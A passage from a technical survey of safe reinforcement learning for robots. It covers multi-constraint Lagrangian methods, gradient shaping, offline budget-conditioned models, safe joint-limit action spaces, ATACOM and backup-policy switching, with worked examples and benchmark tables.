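The speeding multiplier swings between 0 and 40, although its correct value is 4. No single step uses the right mixture, which emerges only in the average over many steps. After T steps, λ_i is at least η times the sum of the excesses J_i − d_i, so the average excess is at most λ_i/(ηT). This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided the multipliers stay bounded. With a small learning rate, the shares of fast, medium and stop approach 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. But these results hold for the average of all the policies during training, and the final policy that the designer saves may be well over a limit.

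A neural network policy changes gradually instead of jumping from one action to another, but it still lags behind the multipliers. A multiplier grows for as long as its cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The penalty is then at its heaviest, so the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then shrinks until the reward outweighs the penalty, and the policy leaves the safe region again. With several limits, the swings affect each other, since a policy change that lowers one cost usually changes the others too.

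Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suspect a second cause. They think the critics' estimates may be poor once the policy moves inside the safe region, because the critics learn mostly from data outside it or near its boundary. When the cost critic predicts that an action will exceed the cost limit, the method tries small random changes to the action and pulls the policy towards the one that best balances a low predicted excess with a small change. This happens only during training and doesn't alter the actions the robot carries out.

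Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tackle the delay with a correction that takes effect as soon as a limit is exceeded. Write g for the excess J − d of one cost. To a first approximation, the smallest change in the policy's parameters that removes the excess has length g/‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ measures how steeply the cost responds to the parameters. For an excess of 10, the length is 2 if the steepness is 5, and 0.2 if it is 50. A correction of fixed strength can overshoot where the cost is steep and be too slow where it is flat. CSPO therefore replaces the multiplier λ in the policy step with

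$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that one correction aims to remove, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The extra term vanishes once the cost is within its limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. But on HalfCheetah, a running task with a two-legged robot, another method, FOCOPS, also met the limit and earned 2,871 points to CSPO's 2,008. The researchers chose α by type of task (0.85 for running, 0.3 for navigation), so CSPO still needs some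 tuning.

Every task in this comparison had only one cost. For several costs, Belouadah and colleagues give a version that adds one correction per constraint, but they leave testing it to later work. If two constraints have the same gradient, this version would correct twice as far as intended, because each correction is large enough to deal with the excess on its own.

Their comparison included two older remedies. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool. The usual update adds up past excesses, while a PID controller also responds to the current excess and its trend. On the task where a simulated car drives past hazards to a series of goals, this version kept the average cost at 24.6 but earned only 6.2 points. PPO with the ordinary multiplier update earned 27.7 points at a cost of 26.8.

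Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, solves a small constrained problem at every update. It looks for the new policy π with the largest predicted gain in reward among those close to the current policy π_k that satisfy

$$J_i(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_i(s,a)\big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The advantage A_i(s, a) is how much more of cost i action a leads to in state s than the current policy's average action does. The prediction is reliable only near the current policy, so the update has to be small. Solving the problem takes more computation than an ordinary gradient step, and approximation errors can leave the policy above a limit. On the four navigation tasks, the algorithm's average costs ranged from 25.0 to 33.3.

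### When cost gradients agree or conflict

With several costs, the policy step combines several gradients. The gradient of cost i is the direction in the space of parameters in which that cost rises fastest, and training moves the policy the opposite way. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

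$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_j}{\|\nabla J_i\|\,\|\nabla J_j\|}$$

Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is at least a threshold κ, so lowering one cost also lowers the other. They conflict if the cosine is −σ or less, so lowering one cost raises the other. Yao and colleagues draw a traffic scene in which keeping the lane and avoiding a collision are redundant, while keeping the lane and staying above a minimum speed conflict. The classification holds only for the current policy and can change during training.

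Redundant or conflicting costs cause trouble for the Lagrangian method before its multipliers settle, although in principle the multipliers can reach values that account for either case. When two redundant costs are both over their limits, both multipliers grow and push the policy roughly twice as hard as needed, which makes it overcautious. When costs conflict, their gradients can hold the policy near its starting point, because any move away from it raises one of the costs.

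Algorithms differ in which cost gradients they use in a policy step:

- **All of them**, each times its multiplier, as in the standard Lagrangian method.
- **One violated constraint at a time.** CRPO, which Tengyu Xu and colleagues published in 2021, improves the reward while all costs are within a tolerance of their limits. Otherwise it picks one violated constraint and takes a step that only lowers that cost, so it needs no multipliers.
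- **Only the worst**, meaning the constraint with the largest excess J_i − d_i. The excess depends on the units, so being 2 over a limit of 20 counts for more than being 1 over a limit of 1.

None of these rules ranks a collision above a speeding violation, so a designer who wants such a priority has to add it separately.

### Gradient Shaping

Yao and colleagues propose to drop gradients that duplicate or oppose one already chosen. At each policy step, their algorithm, GradS, does the following:

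1. Put the N constraints in random order and place the first one in a set G.
2. Go through the others in turn. Add a constraint to G only if its cosine with every member of G lies between −σ and κ.
3. Pick one member of G at random, and use its gradient, times its multiplier and the factor |G|/N, as the only cost gradient in this step.

Suppose a car has constraints on crossing a boundary, driving too fast and driving too slowly. The cosines between their gradients are 0.8 for boundary and fast, −0.7 for fast and slow, and −0.3 for boundary and slow, and both thresholds are 0.5. If fast comes first, it excludes the other two, and the algorithm uses its gradient at one third of full strength. If boundary or slow comes first, G contains both of them, and the algorithm uses one of their gradients at two thirds of full strength. Averaged over all orders, the boundary and slow gradients each have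 a weight of 2/9, and the fast gradient has a weight of 1/9. In the standard method, all three have a weight of 1.

The convergence theorem for GradS assumes that some policy meets all the limits. It bounds the average squared size of the remaining cost gradient, but the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more training and grows with the number of constraints removed per step. If the algorithm removes one constraint per step on average, this term is as large as the maximum squared size that the theorem assumes for any single gradient, so the theorem guarantees very little.

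In Yao and colleagues' circle task, a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path. In their goal task, a point-shaped robot or a car drives to a target. They defined three costs, each 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise: crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, exceeding a maximum speed, and falling below a minimum speed. Some tasks use only the first two costs, which tend to be redundant. The harder tasks use all three, which adds a conflict between the two speed limits.

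On the circle tasks, they combined each way of handling the gradients with four base algorithms, the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. Each result is an average over five random seeds and 20 runs. Unlike the original, their version of CRPO keeps the multipliers and picks one constraint at random at each step, whether or not the policy violates it.

Their safety score, cost-N, is the largest ratio of a cost to its limit:

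$$\text{cost-N} = \max_i \frac{c_i}{\epsilon_i}$$

Here c_i is the cost of a run and ε_i is its limit, so a value of 1 or less means the policy meets every limit. The table gives the reward and the cost-N, averaged over the four base algorithms. These averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results, because several of the averages printed in the paper do not match those results. For example, for the CRPO variant with three constraints, the paper gives an average reward of 504 for the ball, but the individual results average 696. It also gives an average cost-N of 1.44 for the car, but the individual results average 1.46.

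| Circle task | GradS | All gradients | CRPO variant | Worst only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, 2 constraints | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car, 2 constraints | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone, 2 constraints | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, 3 constraints | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
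| Car, 3 constraints | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 4.7 / 2.73 |

The methods differ most clearly on the three-constraint tasks. With all gradients, the car earned almost nothing and still had a cost of nearly three times the limit. A car that hardly moves would produce this result, because it keeps breaking the minimum speed, and Yao and colleagues describe policies stuck near their starting point. Using only the worst constraint failed in the same way. The CRPO variant earned slightly more than GradS but exceeded the limit by almost half.

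However, GradS was not reliably safe. It exceeded the limit in nine of the 20 combinations of task and base algorithm summarized in the table, including all four for the ball with two constraints (cost-N of 1.03 to 1.20) and three of the four for the car with two constraints (up to 1.40, with SAC). The car with three constraints averaged 0.72, but its cost-N with SAC was 1.18, and individual runs varied widely around that figure.

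Yao and colleagues tested the goal tasks only with PPO. For the point robot with two constraints, GradS reached a reward of 16.7 at a cost-N of 0.84, compared with 1.5 and 1.03 when PPO used all gradients. For the car with two constraints, the CRPO variant did slightly better than GradS on both reward (31.4 compared with 30.6) and cost-N (1.03 compared with 1.11). With three constraints, the car met the limits under GradS, but its reward was only 2.2.

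It isn't obvious why GradS has lower costs than the CRPO variant, since it gives the costs less weight on average when the multipliers are equal. The CRPO variant uses each gradient at full strength one third of the time, so each has an average weight of 1/3, while GradS's weights in the example above are 1/9 and 2/9. The multipliers can grow to make up for a low weight, so average strength probably matters less than which gradients are used together. Yao and colleagues argue that random selection neglects a constraint when several others are similar, because the similar ones are chosen more often.

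On the ball task, GradS held up better than the alternatives as the number of constraints grew. But the extra constraints were slightly shifted versions of the existing speed thresholds and boundaries, so they were nearly redundant, which is the case GradS is designed for. Six different requirements on a real robot would be a harder test. GradS also makes every policy step slower because it computes a separate gradient for each constraint and the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients.

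### Learning several budgets from recorded data

In all of these methods, the policy can break limits while it learns, because a multiplier starts to grow only after its cost exceeds the limit. Offline learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded runs, without new interaction. A second motive is that a Lagrangian method trains a policy for one set of limits, so a factory that tightens one of them has to retrain it.

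Conditional sequence models address both problems. The model receives the recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned in the run, and the remaining budget for each cost. It then predicts the action that appears in recorded runs with those totals. As the run goes on, the program subtracts the reward earned and the costs incurred from these totals. An operator can change a limit just by entering a different budget.

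The weak point of conditional sequence modelling is its data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between the requested and actual totals for a single cost. The bound grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of recorded runs that reach the requested combination of reward and cost. A request for high reward at low cost is therefore unreliable if few recorded runs achieved both. Several budgets make this worse. If 10% of the runs stay within each of three independent budgets, only one run in a thousand stays within all three. Bai and colleagues add a cost penalty to the training, whose weight rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier, and give more weight to recorded runs that combine high reward with low cost.

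CORMA, by Ni and colleagues, is built for several budgets. It trains one small network, called an expert, for each constraint. The expert for collisions learns from recorded runs that had few collisions and, among those, a high reward. It predicts how much reward a run can still earn within the remaining collision budget, as a mean μ_i and a variance v_i. Another network, the router, looks at the current state and the remaining budgets and gives each expert a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The program multiplies the weighted predictions together, which results in a normal distribution with the mean

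$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i / v_i}{\sum_i w_i / v_i}$$

It draws the target reward from this distribution and passes it to the network that chooses the action.

Suppose the collision expert predicts 60 with a variance of 25, the speed expert predicts 90 with a variance of 100, and both have a weight of 0.5. The combined mean is 66, much closer to the prediction with the lower variance. It is still higher than 60, the collision expert's estimate of what is achievable within its budget. A more cautious rule would take the lower of the two predictions. In CORMA, the router instead has to learn to put enough weight on the tighter constraint.

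Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on ten simulated tasks with two or three constraints of the same kinds as in the GradS study. Its average cost-N was between 0.89 and 0.98, so it met the limits on all ten. A version that replaced the separate experts with one joint network exceeded the limits on all ten, and a version with no experts exceeded them on six. An older sequence model, adapted to several costs, exceeded them on nine. The strongest competitors, CAPS and CCAC, each exceeded them on three.

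On one task, a simulated drone with three constraints, Ni and colleagues also tested CORMA with combinations of budgets that had not occurred in training, and it kept all three costs within budget. This is encouraging, but one simulated drone is not much evidence that CORMA can handle new budgets in general. CORMA needs 5 milliseconds per decision and the older model needs 8, but the difference matters little for a robot that decides ten times a second.

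### Learning without exceeding a limit

In offline learning, whoever recorded the data took the risk. Li and colleagues prove that a program can learn by trial and error while keeping every policy it runs within all the limits, if it starts with a strictly safe policy (one whose expected costs are below every limit) and knows those costs.

Their algorithm estimates the rewards, the costs and the behaviour of the environment from the runs so far, together with margins of error. It chooses a candidate policy using optimistic estimates, so that it explores. Before running the candidate, it calculates a pessimistic upper estimate u_i of each cost. If any of these is above its limit, the algorithm picks between the candidate and the safe policy at random at the start of the run. Leaving aside some safeguards in the formula, the probability of picking the safe policy is

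$$\psi = \max_i \frac{\max(u_i - d_i,\,0)}{u_i - b_i}$$

where b_i is the safe policy's cost. With a collision limit of 0.1, a safe policy that costs 0.02 and an upper estimate of 0.3 for the candidate, ψ is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. The expected cost of this lottery is at most 0.71 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.3, which is 0.1 after rounding. Because ψ is the largest value over all the constraints, a single uncertain cost is enough to hold the candidate back. As the data accumulate, the margins of error shrink and the algorithm runs the candidate more often.

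Li and colleagues call this zero constraint violation. The guarantee holds with high probability for every policy used during learning, but it covers only expected costs. In the 29% of runs that use the candidate, the expected collision cost may be three times the limit, and the car can still crash.

The assumption of a known safe policy is also more demanding with several limits. Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller for a car, which seems reasonable for limits on collisions and maximum speed. But if the car must also stay above a minimum speed, the controller can't just drive slowly. It also has to satisfy every limit by some margin, and the size of that margin matters a great deal. The main term in the bound on lost reward grows with 1/(d_i − b_i)², where d_i is the limit and b_i is the safe policy's cost. If the safe policy has a cost of 0.09 instead of 0.02 under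 a limit of 0.1, that term is 64 times as large.

If the safe policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can first run that policy repeatedly to measure them, and the guarantee still holds. Without a known safe policy, the algorithm has to find one by experiment. It may then exceed the limits early on, but the total excess doesn't grow with the number of runs. All these results assume finitely many states, and the bound on lost reward grows faster than the number of states, so they don't carry over directly to a robot arm with continuous positions and speeds.

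## Building joint limits into the action space

The kinematic limits of a robot arm are known in advance, so a designer can define the action space to include only actions that respect them. The policy then doesn't have to learn these limits, and they need no cost function, Lagrange multiplier or critic.

### From the network's output to a safe acceleration

Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, worked out such an action space. Their network outputs one number m between −1 and 1 for each joint. At every step, a program computes the lowest and highest acceleration, a_low and a_high, from which the joint can still keep its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk limits at all later times. It then maps m onto this range:

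$$a_{t+1} = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,\big(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}\big)$$

To find a_high, the program calculates the highest acceleration that each of the four limits allows and takes the smallest. It finds a_low in the corresponding way.

Clipping the next position, velocity and so on separately, each to its own limit, is simpler, but it can let a joint pass its position limit because it ignores the stopping distance. Suppose a joint is 0.20 radians from its limit and moving towards it at 1.0 radian per second. It can speed up or slow down by at most 5 radians per second squared, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and there is no jerk limit for now. If the joint accelerates at 5 radians per second squared, it ends the step 0.075 radians short of the limit, so clipping allows it. But the joint is now moving at 1.5 radians per second and needs 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.225 radians to stop, so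 it will overshoot the limit whatever the policy does next.

The correct calculation includes the stopping distance. After one step with acceleration a, the joint has covered 0.1 + 0.005a radians and moves at 1 + 0.1a radians per second. It can still stop in time if

$$(0.1 + 0.005a) + \frac{(1+0.1a)^2}{2 \times 5} \le 0.20$$

which simplifies to a(a + 25) ≤ 0, so a must lie between −25 and 0. The joint can't brake harder than 5, which leaves a range of −5 to 0. An output of m = −1 therefore brakes as hard as possible, m = 0 gives −2.5, and m = 1 keeps the speed constant.

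If the network outputs m = 1, the joint ends the step 0.10 radians from its limit, which is exactly its stopping distance. The next range contains only the value −5, so every m leads to full braking. The range can shrink to a single value but never becomes empty. If a permitted action exists now, one will also exist at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

### What jerk limits add

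A jerk limit prevents the acceleration from changing instantly, so braking takes time to build up. In Kiemel and Kröger's method, the acceleration changes linearly from one step to the next. Suppose the joint in the example has zero acceleration now and a jerk limit of 50 radians per second cubed. It needs a whole step to reach full braking, and its stopping distance grows from 0.10 to about 0.15 radians. Keeping the speed constant for one more step is no longer safe. The permitted range shrinks to between −5 and about −2.1, and m = 0 now gives roughly −3.5.

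The general calculation assumes that the joint will brake as hard as it can after the next step. The acceleration falls at the maximum rate to its minimum and stays there, and the joint reaches its position limit with zero velocity. The program solves these conditions for a_high. It also shifts each change in braking to a step boundary, because the network can intervene only then, and a joint that stopped between two steps would oscillate around its limit.

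This rounding matters at low decision rates. Kiemel and Kröger compared their method with Reflexxes, a software library for robot trajectories that assumes continuous control. At 300 decisions per second, the two produced almost identical movements. At ten per second, the Reflexxes trajectory exceeded both the position and the velocity limit. At four per second, it reached neither limit, leaving part of the joint's range unused. Their calculation took 111 microseconds per joint at each step, or less than a millisecond for an arm with seven joints.

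Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes the safe range by an upper and a lower trajectory and maps every action to a trajectory between them. If two trajectories start from the same state, averaging their accelerations also averages their positions, velocities and jerks at every moment. The average of two values within a fixed interval is also within it, so checking the upper and lower trajectories is enough to ensure that every trajectory between them is safe.

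### What the joint limits cost in performance

Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move all its joints as fast as possible, which means working up to the limits. They compared their action space with two kinds of penalty. The hard penalty set the reward to zero when a joint exceeded a position or velocity limit, while the soft penalty reduced the reward gradually above 50% of the maximum. They evaluated each trained policy on 1,000 runs. The best possible average speed on their scale is about 0.92.

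| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Runs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | Safe action space | 0.91 | 0.0% |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| 20 | Safe action space | 0.88 | 0.0% |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The safe action space barely reduced performance here. But the task favors this approach, because a soft penalty discourages the same positions and speeds that earn the reward. The difference in speed would probably be smaller on a task that rarely takes the joints near their limits.

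More decisions per second helped in this task, but an intermediate rate worked best in one where the arm balanced a ball on a plate while following a path. With 20 decisions per second, the arm kept the ball in place and followed the path in 99.4% of runs, compared with 0.5% at 240 and none at 2.5. Kiemel and Kröger explain that the arm's controller smooths out rapid changes and the ball reacts with a delay, so at a high rate it is hard for the network to learn which action had which effect. They also ran a policy from the balancing task on a real arm at 20 decisions per second. On real hardware, the guarantee covers only the commanded movement, which the arm follows approximately.

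### Why collisions and torques don't fit the scheme

These calculations handle each joint separately, so seven joints need only seven ranges, and the policy can choose any combination of values within them.

Torque limits connect the joints. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, give the standard equation for the torques τ that a movement requires:

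$$\tau = M(\theta)\,\ddot{\theta} + C(\theta,\dot{\theta})\,\dot{\theta} + G(\theta) + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

The terms stand for inertia, forces due to the current motion, gravity and external contact. The mass matrix M has entries that link different joints. Suppose the shoulder's torque is 3 times its own acceleration plus 1 times the elbow's, and its limit is 10. A shoulder acceleration of 3 needs a torque of 9 when the elbow's acceleration is zero, which is within the limit. If the elbow accelerates at 2, the shoulder needs a torque of 11, which exceeds it. Each joint's safe range of accelerations therefore depends on the other joint's acceleration.

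Collisions depend on all the joints too, and the averaging argument doesn't hold for them. An arm may be able to pass a post safely on the left or the right, but the average of those two movements hits the post.

Kiemel and Kröger therefore keep the separate ranges for the kinematic limits and handle collisions and torques by simulating whether the robot could still brake safely. For moving obstacles, Kiemel and colleagues give the task policy and the backup policy the same action space, so the joint limits hold whichever policy is in control.

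### ATACOM: acting along safe directions

*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to build multi-joint constraints into the action space. The method, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), lets the policy act only along directions that keep the constraints satisfied.

A slider runs along a rail that ends at a wall. Its position s is 0 at the wall and negative in front of it, so the constraint is s ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, the remaining distance to the wall, and turns the constraint into the equation s + μ = 0. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a line. With more variables, the solutions form a surface called the constraint manifold. The tangent space at a point on this surface is the set of directions in which one can start moving without leaving it. The slider can only move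 along its line, where each centimetre towards the wall reduces μ by a centimetre.

ATACOM also makes the slack harder to use up as it runs out. It changes at the rate α(μ) times a control signal, where α falls to zero when no slack is left. If the policy chooses an action u, the slider moves towards the wall at the speed

$$\dot{s} = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u$$

With α(μ) = 10μ and μ in metres, the action u = 1 moves the slider at 0.98 metres per second when the wall is 50 centimetres away, 0.71 at 10 centimetres, 0.10 at 1 centimetre, and zero at the wall. The formula slows movement in both directions, so the slider also moves away from the wall slowly at first when u = −1. A robot that can move in a plane has a second tangent direction, parallel to the wall, along which it keeps its full speed.

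With K constraints, there are K slack variables, and one matrix calculation finds the directions that respect all of them. The complete command has three parts:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\,\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger}\,c \;+\; B_u\,u$$

Here u_s is the command to the robot and u_μ is the control signal for the slack. J_u describes how these two change the constraints, and its pseudoinverse J_u† gives the smallest command with a given effect. The first part cancels the drift ψ, which is how the constraints would change without any command, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The second part pulls the robot back with strength λ if its constraint equations c are no longer exactly zero. The last part applies the policy's action u along the tangent directions in B_u. Any standard learning algorithm can choose u, without a backup policy or an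 optimisation problem to solve at every step.

### What ATACOM needs to know

ATACOM needs differentiable constraints because it calculates the tangent directions from their gradients. It also needs a model of how commands move the robot. It doesn't need a model of a nearby person, but it needs an estimate of how fast that person is moving.

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, prove that the robot stays on the manifold if the model is exact and a suitable command always exists. If the model's errors are bounded, so are the constraint violations. The proof requires the constraints at their limits to have independent gradients, so there can't be more of them than the robot has control inputs. A robot moving in a plane has two inputs, so it loses the guarantee if it reaches the safety distance of three obstacles at once. Motor limits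 can also leave no suitable command when fewer constraints are at their limits.

A position limit causes a further problem when the policy controls acceleration, because acceleration has no immediate effect on position. Liu and colleagues replace the position limit with a limit on how fast the robot may approach it, given the distance left. For the joint in the earlier example, a simple rule of this kind would cap its speed at 5 times the remaining distance. With 0.20 radians left and a speed of 1.0 radian per second, the joint is exactly at this cap and must brake fully at once to stay within it. Kiemel and Kröger's range (without a jerk limit) still allows the joint to keep its speed for another step.

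A factor of 10 would let the joint approach its limit faster, but at 0.10 radians from the limit and 1.0 radian per second, it would require a deceleration of 10 radians per second squared, twice what the joint can manage. According to Liu and colleagues, designing constraints that account for motor limits is an open problem. Kiemel and Kröger solve it for single joints, where the stopping distance has an exact formula.

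### ATACOM in simulation and on real robots

Liu and colleagues first trained a point robot to reach a target while avoiding a fixed obstacle. It did not hit the obstacle in any of the 25 training runs for each setting, but its performance depended on α. In the most cautious setting, the robot slowed down so much near obstacles that it failed to reach the target in time. A steeper α gave better results but needs more control steps per second, because the safe directions change more abruptly.

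Moving obstacles were harder. Liu and colleagues tested them with a hand-written policy steering the robot, and varied the information ATACOM had about the obstacles' velocities. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs with ten obstacles moving in circles in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

| Top speed of obstacles relative to robot | Exact velocities | Estimated from noisy positions | Assumed to be zero |
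| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Liu and colleagues report that even with exact velocities, collisions occurred when the obstacles could move as fast as the robot. In these collisions, several constraints were active and no action could satisfy them all. ATACOM accounts only for the current step, so the robot can follow safe directions into a gap that is about to close.

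In their most demanding task, a seven-joint arm played air hockey and had to hit a puck into the opponent's goal. The task has 21 constraints: 14 on the joint angles, five that keep the hand at the right height and within the table's edges, and two that keep other parts of the arm off the table. In simulated training with an accurate model, the arm violated at least one constraint in 0.1% of runs, mainly because it lagged behind its commands and received only 50 of them per second. When the model overestimated the arm's top speed, ATACOM relied on movements that the motors couldn't make, and violations became more frequent. Underestimating the top speed generally reduced violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less often.

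A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of attempts there but in only 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm behaved differently. Liu and colleagues then kept training it on the real robot for 3,000 attempts, which took about 24 hours. It was worse after the first 500 attempts than at the start, but by the end it scored 71% of the time. The largest constraint violation they measured in the evaluations was close to zero. A conventional planning program scored 30% of the time, although it hit the puck harder (1.23 metres per second compared with 0.97) because its designers had optimised it for speed. The result matters mainly because the policy was still exploring while on real hardware, which few designers would risk with a method that has to violate constraints to learn them.

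### Learning the constraints as well

ATACOM needs a formula for every constraint, but there is no simple formula for the distance between a robot and a person's body. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaces the formula with a learned signed distance function, a neural network that predicts how far a point is from a surface. The network is differentiable, so ATACOM can use it directly. Liu and colleagues used this version to get TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, to reach into a shelf, and to hold a cup upright while avoiding a person in the same workspace. Errors in the predicted distance become errors in the constraint, so the designer has to add a margin for them.

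*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with the closing gap. It trains a critic, called the feasibility value function, that predicts future costs from the state alone. The cost at each step is max(k, 0), where k is the original constraint, which is positive when violated. A state from which the robot will get trapped has a positive value even if the robot hasn't violated the constraint yet. ATACOM then uses this value as its constraint and tries to keep it at zero, so its safety depends on the critic's accuracy.

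## Switching to a backup policy when any risk is too high

Limiting each joint to a safe range can't rule out a collision with a moving person. A backup policy can instead take over whenever the task policy chooses an action that is too dangerous. The backup policy serves only to keep the robot safe and earns no reward for the task.

### The switching rule

Let a^T be the action that the task policy proposes in state s, and a^B the action of the backup policy. Each requirement i has a risk measure ρ_i and a risk threshold ε_i. The robot carries out

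$$a = \begin{cases} a^T & \text{if } \rho_i(s,a^T) \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i \\ a^B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One control step goes as follows:

1. The task policy reads the state and proposes an acceleration for every joint.
2. The program estimates each risk of this action, for example 0.04 for hitting the person, 0.01 for the table and 0.09 for the arm hitting itself.
3. It compares each risk with its own threshold. With thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, the third risk is too high.
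4. It discards the whole proposal, including the accelerations of joints that were in no danger, and carries out the backup policy's action instead.

All of this has to finish before the next decision is due, so Kiemel and Kröger's program works one step ahead, checking the next movement while the arm carries out the current one.

The risk of a proposed action depends on which policy acts after it. Kiemel and colleagues define the risk as the chance of a collision if the backup policy takes over immediately. This can be much lower than the chance that the robot will actually collide, but it is still a sensible basis for permitting an action, because the program can switch to the backup policy at the next step. Using a single backup policy for every estimate also avoids the problem in the example of the car caught between two others, where each estimate was based on a different evasive movement.

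### Flicker and separate thresholds

With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth between the two policies. Suppose the arm's target is next to the person's hand and the threshold is 0.30. The task policy moves the arm towards the target until the risk of its next action is 0.31. The backup policy then moves the arm away, the risk falls to 0.28, and the task policy moves it back towards the target. At ten decisions a second, this can happen several times a second, and the arm never reaches its target.

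The usual remedy for rapid switching, which CoFreeVLA's safety gate also uses, is hysteresis, where the threshold for entering backup mode is higher than the threshold for leaving it. If the backup policy takes over when the risk rises above 0.30 and gives up control only when it falls below 0.10, the arm moves well away before it tries the task again. With several requirements, one high risk is enough to start backup mode, but all the risks must be below their lower thresholds to end it. Each added requirement can keep the robot in backup mode for longer.

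*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) tested this on two simulated machines, a cart that balances a pole and a flying drone. The main risk measure is the number of steps the backup policy would need to bring the machine into a calm state, averaged over the worst 10% of predictions. A second critic tracks the distance to failure and triggers the backup policy if that distance gets too small.

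For the cart, entering backup mode above 70 steps and leaving it below 30 gave the best compromise. A single threshold of 30 prevented every failure, but the cart reached few of its targets. With a single threshold of 70, it reached more targets but failed far more often. The entry threshold was the same as in the best setting, so the additional failures came from leaving backup mode too early. Hysteresis doesn't always help, though, because on the drone equal thresholds were safest and separate ones made its behaviour less stable.

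Even with the best setting, the cart failed up to 27 times in a training session of 500,000 steps, although some sessions had no failures. In every failure, the backup policy was already in control but had taken over too late. The critics' estimates differed widely beforehand, which suggests that the backup policy had little training in those situations. The number of failures varied between sessions mainly because the backup policies differed. One backup policy had no failures in three sessions, while the worst had more than 25.

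### Braking as the backup

The simplest backup for a robot arm is to stop. Kiemel and Kröger (2022) simulate each proposed movement followed by a braking trajectory that brings every joint to a standstill. If the simulation shows no collision and no excessive torque, the arm carries out the proposed movement. Otherwise it brakes, following the trajectory that passed the check one step earlier.

This guarantees safety under certain conditions. The arm starts at rest and never begins a movement without a checked way to stop. Once stopped, it stays safe as long as its base is fixed and nothing else moves. The simulation also has to be accurate, so the program treats any distance below one centimetre as a collision.

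Kiemel and Kröger measured the downside of switching to the backup policy using ARMAR-6, a simulated humanoid robot that reaches for a separate target with each arm. The table shows averages over 900 runs of eight seconds each.

| Use of the braking check | Targets per run | Runs with a collision | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18.6 | 64.8% | – |
| Only after training | 14.9 | 0% | 23.0% |
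| During and after training | 16.1 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Same, with rewards based on planned positions | 17.6 | 0% | 7.0% |

If the check is active during training, the policy learns to avoid movements that lead to braking. The last version reaches only 5% fewer targets. Its reward uses planned positions instead of the measured ones, which lag behind.

Enforcing torque limits reduced performance more in one test. With the permitted torque reduced by 40%, two industrial arms exceeded it in 84% of runs without the torque check. The check prevented every violation, but the number of targets per run fell from 8.4 to 6.2. Kiemel and Kröger had trained this policy with the collision check but not the torque check, so training with both might have made the drop smaller.

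### A backup policy that learns to evade

A thrown ball or a person's moving arm can still hit a robot that has braked to a stop, so Kiemel and colleagues train a backup policy to move out of the way. Its reward increases with the distance to moving obstacles, to fixed obstacles and between the robot's own links, each weighted separately. Beyond a certain distance, moving further away adds no reward. The reward is never negative, so the policy can't gain by colliding to end a run early, and a run without a collision gets a bonus.

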